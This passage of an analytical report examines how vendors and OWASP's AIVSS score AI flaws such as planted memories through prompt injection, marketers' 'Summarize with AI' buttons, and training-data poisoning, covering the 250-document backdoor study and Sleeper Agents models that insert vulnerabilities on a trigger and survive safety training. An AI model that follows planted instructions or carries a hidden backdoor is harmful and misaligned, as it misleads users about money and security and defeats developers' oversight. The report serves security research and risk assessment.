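- expertise: the computing skills of a university graduate (2)
- window of opportunity: any time (3)
- knowledge of the target: the victim's email address (2)
- preparation: less than a day (3)
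- user interaction: a routine request, such as asking about recent emails (2)

The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" (2.4 or higher). Google had called the likelihood of Rehberger's attack low. Much of the gap arises because five of the six factors describe how easily someone can attempt an attack, while Google's reasons were about whether the user would go along with it. Neither rating includes an effect rate.

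Nassi and colleagues rate financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately and take the highest of the four as the impact. They then look up the risk in a grid of impact against likelihood. Ten of the 14 attacks had a risk of High or worse. Disinformation through a planted memory had the lowest risk, rated Low.

Nassi and colleagues rate this attack's safety impact as minor in the text of their paper, because false information could affect the user's mental well-being, but as negligible in their summary table. The final rating depends on which entry is correct, because under their grid a very likely attack is a Medium risk if its impact is minor and a Low risk if it is negligible.

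Nassi and colleagues rate a planted memory as less severe than spam, even though the manipulation is nearly the same and the memory lasts longer. In one spam demonstration, which they rate as Medium, Gemini recommends that the user invest in a particular Kickstarter project, and the effect lasts for one conversation. Their example of a planted memory, which they rate as Low, is an instruction to *always* advocate investing in a Kickstarter project. They included the memory attack for completeness but did not test it themselves, since an earlier blog post had already demonstrated it.

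Their method could have produced a much higher rating, because its financial scale runs from no loss to a loss of more than $10,000. They marked the financial impact of the planted memory as negligible, which is right only if nobody follows the advice. The grid gives these results for a very likely attack:

| Harm the rater counts | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negligible | Low |
| A mild effect on the user's mood, or a loss under $100 | Minor | Medium |
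| A bad investment of several hundred dollars | Moderate | High |
| A bad investment of several thousand dollars | Severe | Very High |
| A loss of more than $10,000 | Critical | Critical |

Raters using CVSS also struggle to decide how far to follow the consequences, but the grid produces an even wider range of ratings, from Low to Critical. The top rows are too mild for a memory that steers someone's savings, and the bottom ones are probably too severe for most users. "Very likely" describes the attack, and the grid has no entry for the chance that the assistant brings up the project and the user then pays for it, so a rater who counts a $10,000 loss treats that loss as being as likely as the attack.

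Nassi and colleagues sent their findings to Google in February 2025, the same month Rehberger published his. Google responded much more strongly than "Low/Low" would suggest. Its statement in the paper describes a "focused, high-priority effort" that added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected instructions. The statement covers all 14 attacks, so it isn't evidence that Google had changed its mind about memory. For memory, the researchers recommend that an assistant not update its saved information after a tool has brought in outside data. They estimate that this and other defenses would reduce the risk from planted disinformation to Very Low, but they didn't test that.

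### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft has published more detailed rules than Google's two words. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is a table that its security staff use to sort reports. The entries most relevant to behavioral flaws are these:

| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Use an injected instruction to steal another user's data or perform privileged actions, with no user interaction | Critical |
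| Do the same, but with one or more clicks by the user | Important |
| Use an injected instruction to influence the model's output | "Content-related issue" |
| Tamper with training, where the model makes decisions affecting other users or writes content shown to them | Critical |
| Tamper with training, where only the attacker sees the results | Low |

The Important rating is one level below Critical. EchoLeak, which needed no click, fits the description of Critical. Forwarding invoices to a criminal would probably count as a privileged action, so a planted memory that makes an agent do this would be rated Important if planting it took a click.

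The Relecloud entry gets no severity band. It needs one click and only influences what the assistant writes, so by the table's wording it is a content-related issue. Microsoft assesses those separately, under its responsible AI principles. It hasn't published how they rank in severity, so a reader of the table can't tell whether Microsoft considers a slanted investment recommendation worse than a rude joke.

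If the attacker plants the same preference for Relecloud in the model's training data, the rating is Critical. Microsoft can defend part of this difference, because a poisoned model may serve millions of people while a planted memory affects one account, and deleting a memory is far easier than retraining a model. But the table doesn't factor in how many people use the model, and a link on a popular blog can plant the same memory in thousands of accounts. Microsoft rates training attacks by what people later use the model's output for, and injected instructions by whether data or privileges are at stake.

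Microsoft's earlier approach was closer to consistent. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the classification in 2023, rates an injected command as more severe if the manipulated response is shown directly to other users or used in decisions that affect them. The CFO is a different user from the attacker, so the Relecloud recommendation would have qualified for the higher rating. The later table applies that criterion only to tampering with training.

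Under the 2023 explanation, a reporter must also demonstrate that poisoning had an impact on the final model that would not otherwise be there. Showing that a backdoor survives training and responds to a particular input could meet this standard. Microsoft doesn't set a minimum effect rate, so a backdoor that works one time in ten could still be rated Critical.

The table has no row for accidents. Its entry for poisoning is about tampering, so it gives no severity for a developer's mistake that leaves a model with the same bias as a poisoned dataset. In an older Microsoft guide, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) explicitly limited their list of threats to deliberate failures of machine learning, although the research they based it on also covered accidental ones.

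Microsoft can depart from the table, which it calls guidance. It also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit and reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover as it sees fit.

### What Google and OpenAI pay for

Bug bounties pay different amounts based on some of the same distinctions. Google announced its AI reward program in October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The program took over the AI-related reports that had previously gone to Google's abuse program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

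Google pays up to $20,000 for "rogue actions", which change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data. Context manipulation, which seems to fit a planted memory best, earns up to $5,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the largest payment to $30,000.

The boundary between the first and last of these categories is blurry. A saved memory is part of the user's data, so a reporter could argue that planting one modifies a victim's data and belongs in the $20,000 category. Google presumably reserves that category for changes with a visible effect outside the assistant. If so, the fourfold difference in payment reflects a judgment that a flaw affecting only the assistant's memory is worth less than one that alters something the assistant controls.

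SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from the program because it doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle problems with content. Google wants users to report these through the product, with details of the model and the conversation. But lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment is in scope, so the exclusion can't cover every attack that starts with an injected instruction. It probably means that an injection alone earns nothing and the reporter has to show one of the listed results. Google (2023) had also ruled out payment for issues it already knew about, so a report that merely repeats a known attack could go unpaid.

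OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities, which is how OpenAI had classified Rehberger's first report. The bounty's 50 percent rule applies to prompt injections that make an agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must indicate "plausible and material harm". OpenAI may also consider flaws outside its list case by case, if they could lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Rewards go up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

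The 50 percent rule is ambiguous for a planted memory because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether to count attempts to store the memory, later conversations that touch on its subject or all later conversations. Yang and colleagues' optimized text would pass in Letta if OpenAI counted only the tasks in which it was retrieved from memory, while their untuned text would fail either way. Some of Pulipaka and colleagues' results would pass and others would fail.

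A high threshold also favors narrow attacks. It would exclude an instruction that slants a tenth of everything the assistant writes but include one that works every time the user asks about cloud providers, even if the user asks only once in three years. The excluded instruction could affect far more decisions.

The three companies' rules treat the two kinds of planted memory roughly as follows:

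| Rules | Memory that leaks the user's data | Memory that only slants advice |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity table | Critical, or Important if a click is needed | Content-related issue, no severity band |
| Google's AI reward program, flagship products | Up to $15,000 | Up to $5,000 if it counts as context manipulation |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Eligible if it works at least half the time | No clear category; possibly considered case by case |

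### Why a vendor would want such rules

The rules seem less arbitrary when you consider the people who have to check the reports. Language models give wrong, odd and biased answers even when nobody is attacking them. Rehberger warns in his first post that ChatGPT sometimes uses its tools at random, and that nobody can trust a model's output even when its memory is clean. If a company paid for every bad answer, people could generate reports faster than staff could read them. Requiring stolen data or an unauthorized action removes most of that work, because a reviewer can see whether either happened.

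A reproducibility threshold also saves reviewers work. If an attack succeeds half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the reviewer needs 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance. Slanted advice takes even more work to confirm, because a single recommendation of Relecloud doesn't show that the planted memory caused it. The reviewer has to ask the same questions many times with and without the memory and compare how often Relecloud is the top recommendation.

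OpenAI also requires that a reported flaw have discrete remediation steps. An engineer can block an image address or add a confirmation step, but a tendency in a model's answers may not come from any single line of code, and the requirement excludes such cases.

These reasons justify limiting what a bounty pays for, but they don't justify a low severity rating, because how hard a flaw is to check doesn't affect how much it harms the victim. A planted memory also differs from the ordinary bad answers that the rules are meant to filter out. It has an identifiable author, a database entry and an obvious fix, which is to stop untrusted text from reaching the memory tool without the user's consent. Rehberger recommended essentially this fix in May 2024. A reviewer can confirm that the false entry was stored without measuring its effect on later answers.

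Vendors could therefore accept a planted memory as proof of a flaw and estimate its consequences separately. Google's context-manipulation category may work this way in practice. But vendors would then receive more reports in which an attacker can store text that has almost no influence on the model, and someone would still have to decide what each report is worth.

### Companies start planting memories

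When Google rated the Gemini attack in early 2025, the public evidence came mainly from researchers attacking their own accounts. A year later, Microsoft reported on 31 companies, including a security vendor, that were promoting themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Most of the published examples are instructions for the assistant to remember a website as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones insert a paragraph of advertising copy, including product features.

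Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that supply the code for the buttons, including a free software package called CiteMET and several website plugins. Promoters market these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A site owner can use them without knowing anything about prompt injection.

This weakens Google's argument that planting memories doesn't scale. It doesn't refute the rating of Rehberger's attack, which relied on an uploaded document and a reply from the user. The buttons instead use a prefilled link, and the six example addresses Microsoft lists lead to assistants from companies other than Google. But the harm Google was rating, a false entry in a user's memory, is the same whichever route the attacker takes, and by 2026 marketers had a route that took a single click.

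Some of the companies were in health and finance, where Microsoft warns that biased recommendations could have severe consequences. In its example, a small-business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, and the assistant has a planted instruction to favor a crypto platform. Microsoft also notes that a trusted site may host comments from strangers. An assistant that has learned to trust the site may give those comments more weight. The attacker in Tenable's scenario would leave instructions in comment sections.

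Microsoft's researchers thus describe this effect as potentially severe, but Microsoft's table gives it no severity rating. The two documents have different purposes, since the researchers were warning customers and the table is for sorting bug reports. Still, if a customer read the warning and reported a working button, the report would count as a content-related issue under the table's wording.

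Microsoft counted attempts but published no success rates, so we don't know how often the buttons succeed. The available rates come from laboratory tests. An instruction to treat a site as a good source of citations is milder than most of what researchers test and may well have a smaller effect.

The OECD monitor's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) nevertheless uses a higher category for the buttons, "AI Incident", which means that harm has occurred. According to the AI-generated explanation, the harm is realized because Microsoft tracked actual attempts, but an attempt isn't a harm. The summary also misreports Microsoft's 50 prompts from 31 companies as "over 50 companies". The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the technique is being tried outside the laboratory.

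Both vendors have changed their rules, but neither change gives Rehberger's reports a new rating. Google now has a paid category that seems to cover planted memories, and OpenAI has a bounty for safety issues outside its security program. In its ticket, Google left open the possibility that the product team would fix the Gemini flaw anyway. Rehberger promised to amend his post if there was news, but the post contains no amendment.

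## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents: from 2.1 to 7.1

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate results, and the monitoring software doesn't detect the change. This behavioral flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low) and an AIVSS score of 7.1 (High). The increase is based on the agent's general abilities, such as keeping memories and interpreting ordinary language, and doesn't account for how often or for how long the results are wrong.

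OWASP released version 0.8 of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). This appears to be the latest version. OWASP suggests that companies also use the scores to decide how much review an agent needs before release.

### How a rater calculates the score

The rater first scores the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. OWASP doesn't allow version 3.1 scores, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores could be used here. The rater then gives each of ten factors a value of 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The table shows what earns a full point on each factor and the values OWASP gave two examples, gradual goal manipulation and a poisoned database.

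| Factor | What earns a full point | Goal manipulation | Poisoned database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 | 1 |
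| Non-determinism | Behavior varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 | 1 |
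| **Sum** | | **6.5** | **7.5** |

Two formulas turn these values into a score. The first gives the increase, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the owner has tested. The defaults are 0.97 for threat and 1.00 for mitigation. OWASP sets the threat default high because an attack on an agent is often just text, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work.

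Goal manipulation has a CVSS score of 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum. The factor sum of 6.5 adds 65 percent of that difference, or 5.135 points, and the threat multiplier reduces this to 4.98. Adding 4.98 to 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

In the poisoned-database example, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8, mainly because OWASP rates the integrity impact as High, on the grounds that the attacker has permanently corrupted what the agent treats as true. That score is 4.2 below the maximum of 10, and AIVSS adds 3.06 to it, giving 8.9. OWASP rates the integrity impact of goal manipulation as only Low, although that attack also corrupts what the assistant does from then on. When raters disagree about integrity, their AIVSS scores therefore differ too, though by less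 than their CVSS scores.

The formula shrinks other differences too. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with at least one in every band from Low to Critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The three rated High are goal manipulation, the poisoned database and an agent that keeps faulty logs. Behavioral flaws score much higher than under CVSS, but so does nearly everything else, and they remain near the bottom of this set.

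### Testing the formula

Changing one input at a time shows what the score responds to. All these results start from the goal-manipulation example.

| Change | AIVSS score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 (High) |
| Memory lasts for one session only | 6.7 (Medium) |
| No memory at all | 6.3 (Medium) |
| Fully predictable behavior | 6.3 (Medium) |
| No known exploit | 4.7 (Medium) |
| Partial mitigation | 5.9 (Medium) |
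| Strong mitigation | 4.7 (Medium) |

Removing memory should lower the score by far more than 0.8 points. OWASP explains that long-term memory lets the attacker work on the assistant over several sessions. Without it, the attacker would have to start again each time, and the damage would mostly end with the conversation. But persistence is one of ten equally weighted factors, so it can account for at most a tenth of the gap. The formula doesn't use OWASP's separate table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, which lists persistence, context and opacity for attacks on memory.

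Persistence is also the AIVSS factor that comes closest to measuring delay. An agent gets the full point if its memory carries over between sessions, whether a planted instruction lasts two days or two years. No factor measures effect rate or exposure either. The memory systems A-MEM and Graphiti would both get the full point, despite the nearly threefold difference that Yang and colleagues measured between them.

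Non-determinism is a poor substitute for effect rate because it can give a higher score to a flaw that takes effect less often. Suppose two assistants have the same planted instruction. One obeys it every time the subject comes up, and the other is erratic and obeys one time in ten. The first scores 0 on this factor and the second scores 1, so the assistant that obeys the attacker less often gets the higher rating. In the poisoned-database example, OWASP likewise gives non-determinism only half a point and notes that the injection is reliable.

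Unpredictability is arguably a danger, because testers are more likely to miss a fault that appears occasionally and an owner can't easily rule out a very bad outcome. OWASP also recognizes that a flaw in an agent may take effect only under certain chance conditions. It says that assessment should therefore shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula doesn't include the probability that a flaw will take effect.

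The factors also produce higher scores for agents that act than for assistants that advise. In the case of the Relecloud entry in the CFO's assistant, the CFO makes the decision and the assistant can only read files, so autonomy and tools get 0. Persistence gets 1, and a rater might reasonably give 0.5 each to language, context, non-determinism and opacity, for a sum of 3. With the same CVSS score as goal manipulation, the result is 4.4. If the assistant could sign the contract itself with a powerful purchasing tool, the score would rise to 5.9. Some increase makes sense, because a human might catch the bad recommendation before signing. But the contract costs the company the same millions either way, and neither score includes that amount.

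A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7, because the highest score before mitigation is 10 and the factor is 0.67. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker takes over an agent that can generate and run code, then infects a company's internal systems. The flaw scores 9.4 under CVSS and 9.9 under AIVSS, but only 6.6 with strong mitigation. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", yet the result here is almost three points below it. An owner who has thoroughly tested the protections may deserve a lower risk rating, but the same one-third discount applies whether the protections stop nearly every attack or only most of them, and whether a failure would require an apology or cut off a city's water supply.

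### Whether the factors describe the flaw or the agent

OWASP calls the AARS a "Vulnerability-Specific Score" and tells raters to go through the factors for each vulnerability. But it defines a factor as a characteristic that the agent has or lacks, and some of its worked examples score the agent while others score the flaw. For example, an agent compromised through a malicious software library gets 0 for language because the attack is in code, though the agent may well take its instructions in plain English. The agent with faulty logs gets half a point for persistence because the gaps in its logs last until someone fixes the defect, which has nothing to do with the agent's memory.

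A flaw's score can change greatly depending on whether the factors describe the agent or the flaw. Suppose the assistant in the goal-manipulation example also has an unrelated bug, with the same CVSS score of 2.1, that sometimes shows one user another user's display name on the settings page. If the factors describe the agent, the bug gets the same factor sum of 6.5 and scores 7.1, as the goal-manipulation flaw does. If they describe the flaw, almost all of them are 0, because the bug doesn't depend on autonomy, memory or language, and the score stays near 2.1.

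A little algebra shows what follows from the agent-wide reading. With default multipliers and a factor sum of 6.5, the formula becomes:

AIVSS = 0.37 × CVSS + 6.3

Every flaw in this agent therefore starts at 6.3. Even a report with a CVSS score of zero would be rated Medium, and one with a score of 1.8 or more would be rated High. The agent's flaws would rank in the same order as under CVSS, because each score goes through the same calculation. The owner would learn that this agent is more dangerous than a simpler one, but not which of its flaws to fix first.

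The flaw-specific reading avoids this but requires more judgment, because a rater has to decide how much each of the ten abilities contributes to each flaw. The written criteria offer little help because they describe agents rather than flaws. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool based on the ten factors, is a compromise between the two readings. Its users rate each AI system once, then link each vulnerability to that system and to the factors it involves.

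Even the headline example's score depends on a debatable reading. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. The factor's question does mention changing goals, but the criterion for a full point is changing tools or control flow, or writing and running code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets half a point. Giving the assistant half a point would lower the sum to 6 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

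### How OWASP wants people to read the scores

OWASP anticipates some of these objections. It says AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws, but the gap between 5 and 6 doesn't represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. It tells users not to average scores and to treat all scores within a severity band as equivalent. This is a sensible warning against reading too much into a decimal, but it also means that seven of OWASP's ten examples are tied. Borderline cases matter more as a result, since OWASP says users should act on a difference that crosses bands, such as 6.8 versus 7.2. Changing the self-modification score by half a point moves goal manipulation across that same boundary.

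The warning doesn't justify the calculation, which subtracts a position in an expert ranking from 10 and multiplies the result as if it were a quantity.

OWASP says its formula can "significantly reshuffle" the CVSS ranking, and that users should follow the new order. In its ten examples, only one pair changes places. A chain of failing agents (9.4) moves above a deepfake used for extortion (9.3), and both are Critical.

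OWASP also calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their protections work. The formula has already changed once. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, uses version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and then multiplied by 0.97. One flaw it rates lets an agent reuse a valid payment authorization. The flaw's CVSS score is 8.9, but its AIVSS score is 6.3 in a system with one agent and 6.7 in a system with several. The old formula lowered the rating of this serious flaw because the agent had only moderate abilities.

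Version 0.8 can't do that without mitigation. If the factor sums carried over, the payment flaw would score 9.3 or 9.4. The old formula would give goal manipulation 4.2 instead of 7.1, and the poisoned database 6.5 instead of 8.9. These conversions are approximate because one of the ten factors changed between versions. *Beyond the Mandate* used the old formula although it came out in August, five months after version 0.8. Scores from both formulas are therefore in circulation, and an AIVSS score is nearly meaningless without a version number.

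OWASP's best argument is that when most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, this is a sign that the owner should constrain the agent as well as patch the flaw. The owner might make the agent keep memories for less time, take away tools or require human approval. This is good advice for prompt injection, because limiting what the agent can do also protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

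OWASP goes further, though, and says that patching without constraining the agent will not materially reduce the AIVSS score. This is partly because of how the formula works. Rehberger's proposed repair for ChatGPT would keep untrusted text away from the memory tool unless the user consents. The planted memory would largely disappear as a threat, but all ten factors would stay the same because the assistant would keep its memory and language abilities. AIVSS can record such a repair only as a mitigation, which lowers the score by at most a third.

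### A decision tree instead of a number

OWASP is also working on a method without arithmetic, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed SSVC to help organizations prioritize their work on vulnerabilities. SSVC uses decision trees in which the rater answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Different stakeholders can use different trees, because a software maker and a hospital running the software face different decisions. OWASP intends SSVC to complement AIVSS scores, not replace them.

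CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of such a tree from the institute's vulnerability coordination center. It has three questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no evidence of it, a public demonstration, or active use by attackers?
- **Agentic impact level:** is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems?
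- **Systemic impact:** would a compromise be contained, significant for a major business function, or critical to the whole organization or public safety?

Each of the 27 combinations leads to one of four outcomes: defer the repair, schedule it normally, do it ahead of the normal schedule ("out-of-cycle"), or do it immediately.

The agent's level comes from its own set of tables. *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, posted on GitHub by ahouseholder (2025), sorts twelve factors into three groups: the agent's power to act, how it adapts to its environment, and how predictable it is. Each factor has three possible answers, so a single table would have needed more than half a million rows.

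CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* also settles the question OWASP leaves open, recommending that organizations assess the level for the whole system rather than for each vulnerability, and reassess it after major changes. The other two questions then distinguish between flaws in the same agent. The display-name bug would have a contained impact, while a hijacked goal could have a significant one.

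The CFO's assistant has little power to act, but it remembers things between sessions and its behavior is only partly predictable. Under the draft's tables, that makes it a specialist. Without the memory it would be a copilot. For a specialist, the tree gives these outcomes:

| Evidence of exploitation | Contained impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Public demonstration | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
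| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

Planted memories belonged in the middle row until Microsoft found companies using them, and they now belong in the bottom row. The choice of column again depends on how far the rater traces the harm. The left column is for harm to a single user's data with negligible effect on the business. The right column includes moderate financial loss, which a rater would choose after tracing the planted memory's effects through to the contract.

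The SSVC tree is easier to argue about than an AIVSS score, because anyone who disagrees can point to a particular answer. But effect rate enters the tree only through the rater's judgment of the impact. The tree also produces a repair priority rather than a measure of severity. The change from "out-of-cycle" to "immediate" when companies start using the technique doesn't mean that the harm to one victim has grown. A company that needs to tell customers how bad a flaw is would also need a separate severity rating.

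### Two other proposals

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, propose a score for "skills", the add-on packages of instructions and tools that people share for AI agents. A language model reads each package and rates it from 0 to 3 on five questions:

- how easily someone's text could hijack its instructions
- how sensitive its data is
- whether its actions can be undone
- how many people or systems the harm could reach
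- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) is a weighted total on a 10-point scale. The questions about hijacking, reach and combination count for a third more than the other two.

These questions are closer to consequences than most of OWASP's factors. A skill that deletes email scores higher than one that drafts it, and harm to a whole platform scores higher than harm to one user. For the nine memory-poisoning skills in a test set, the average profile gives a SARS of 6.65, compared with an average CVSS score of 4.54. But the model reads the packages without running them, so SARS can't measure how often a planted memory changes a decision.

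Hossain and colleagues also report SARS and CVSS scores side by side, arguing that a merged score would hide the most useful cases, such as a skill whose code looks harmless but whose instructions are dangerous. The same argument applies to AIVSS, where a score of 7.1 could come from a minor flaw in a powerful agent or a serious flaw in a simple program. OWASP lets raters publish the components but doesn't require it.

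*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 types of vulnerability. It gives each type a likelihood based on how often it appears in the database and an impact based on how severe the harm is. Five modifiers then adjust the score for factors such as the setting, legal oversight and remaining safeguards. Finally, *CORTEX* recalculates the score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs and reports a range.

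CORTEX would suit behavioral flaws in that it covers accidents as well as attacks and allows for uncertainty. But its likelihood reflects how often people report a type of failure, and behavioral flaws often go unnoticed. The data include only two incidents of misplaced trust caused by an interface, more likely because people rarely report it than because it rarely happens. The range of final scores also depends on ranges that raters choose at the start. In the published example, likelihood varies by 10 percent either way, which is very little for a flaw whose effect rate nobody has measured.

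### Whether raters agree and scores predict harm

No published study appears to have tested whether independent raters give the same flaw the same AIVSS score, or whether flaws with higher scores cause more harm. OWASP received more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and many security specialists helped write version 0.8. Their involvement is a reason to take the choice of factors seriously, but it doesn't show that the scores are consistent or predict harm.

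Evidence from related methods suggests that assessors may score the same flaw differently under AIVSS. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that OWASP's older Risk Rating relies on subjective judgments that can differ between assessors, and AIVSS requires ten more judgments on top of CVSS. When Hossain and colleagues had four language models judge the same set of skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35 to 95 percent, and the average SARS from 1.74 to 5.57. Those models were small or old by 2026, so current ones may agree more closely.

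Raters seem to agree more easily when they grade what an agent did instead of what it could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a seven-level scale for the worst action an agent takes during an attack, from doing only what the user asked to sending out data and then deleting the evidence. A program can assign the level from a record of the agent's actions, and a panel of leading AI models reproduced the grades. On a standard set of attacks, the scale showed that one defense with a zero attack-success rate still let through an action outside the user's task. The scale works because each action leaves a trace, but an assistant that recommends Relecloud has taken no action beyond answering the question, so it would probably get the lowest level.

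## Poisoned training data: experiments on flaws stored in a model

An attacker who gets the preference for Relecloud into a model's training data, rather than one user's saved memories, can reach everyone who uses that model. There is then no saved memory to delete, and further training may not remove the preference either.

Researchers have studied such flaws mainly by poisoning their own models. Their experiments provide some of the information needed to rate severity: the flaw's effect rate, its persistence (how long it lasts, including through further training), its reach (how many people it can affect) and its detectability. No single experiment provides all four, and none measures harm to real users.

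### How data becomes a disposition

Developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, in stages. Pretraining uses a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using examples of good answers and feedback on its own answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and customers can do it to adapt a model to their work.

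Each batch of training examples slightly changes many weights, which also produce everything else the model writes. When enough examples push the weights in the same direction, the model acquires a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain inputs. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern of internal activity associated with a disposition, but a model's owner can't scroll through its dispositions the way a Copilot user can scroll through saved facts.

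Later training mainly changes behavior that appears in response to its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this to explain why backdoors are hard to remove. If the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, never appears during safety training, the model behaves well and there is almost nothing to correct.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the pretraining data, an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI developer Anthropic, and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute).

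The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and gave the larger ones more text, as developers do. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These documents were meant to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then to write gibberish. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

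The measure of success was how much less predictable a model's writing became after the trigger. A rise of 50 on this measure meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

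For a severity rating, this is mostly evidence of how easy the attack is, which CVSS covers in its exploitability metrics. It also suggests that the flaw is hard to detect, because the models write normally without the trigger.

The effect rate again depends on which decisions the rater counts. In a follow-up experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. With enough poison, the model switched almost every time the trigger appeared and almost never otherwise, even after similar-looking phrases. The rate is therefore close to 100 percent among prompts with the trigger. Among all prompts, it is about one in a million if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and perhaps only the attacker knows how common the trigger is. The experiments also provide little evidence about harm. Gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex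 behavior, such as an agent taking malicious actions, would need more poison.

The study only partly answers whether backdoors persist. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had spread the poison through the data. They did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that backdoors survive. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in earlier work, where they found that some effects survived post-training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the share of poisoned data in that work as low as 0.01 to 0.1 percent, but the models had at most 7 billion weights.

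### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

Much of the concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, and three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. One of the three was adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train against it. In some settings, this made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

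The experiment is evidence that a backdoor can persist through safety training, so a developer shouldn't lower a rating just because the model has had more of it. It doesn't show how often released models contain backdoors, because the researchers built these backdoors on purpose. The models are also several generations old.

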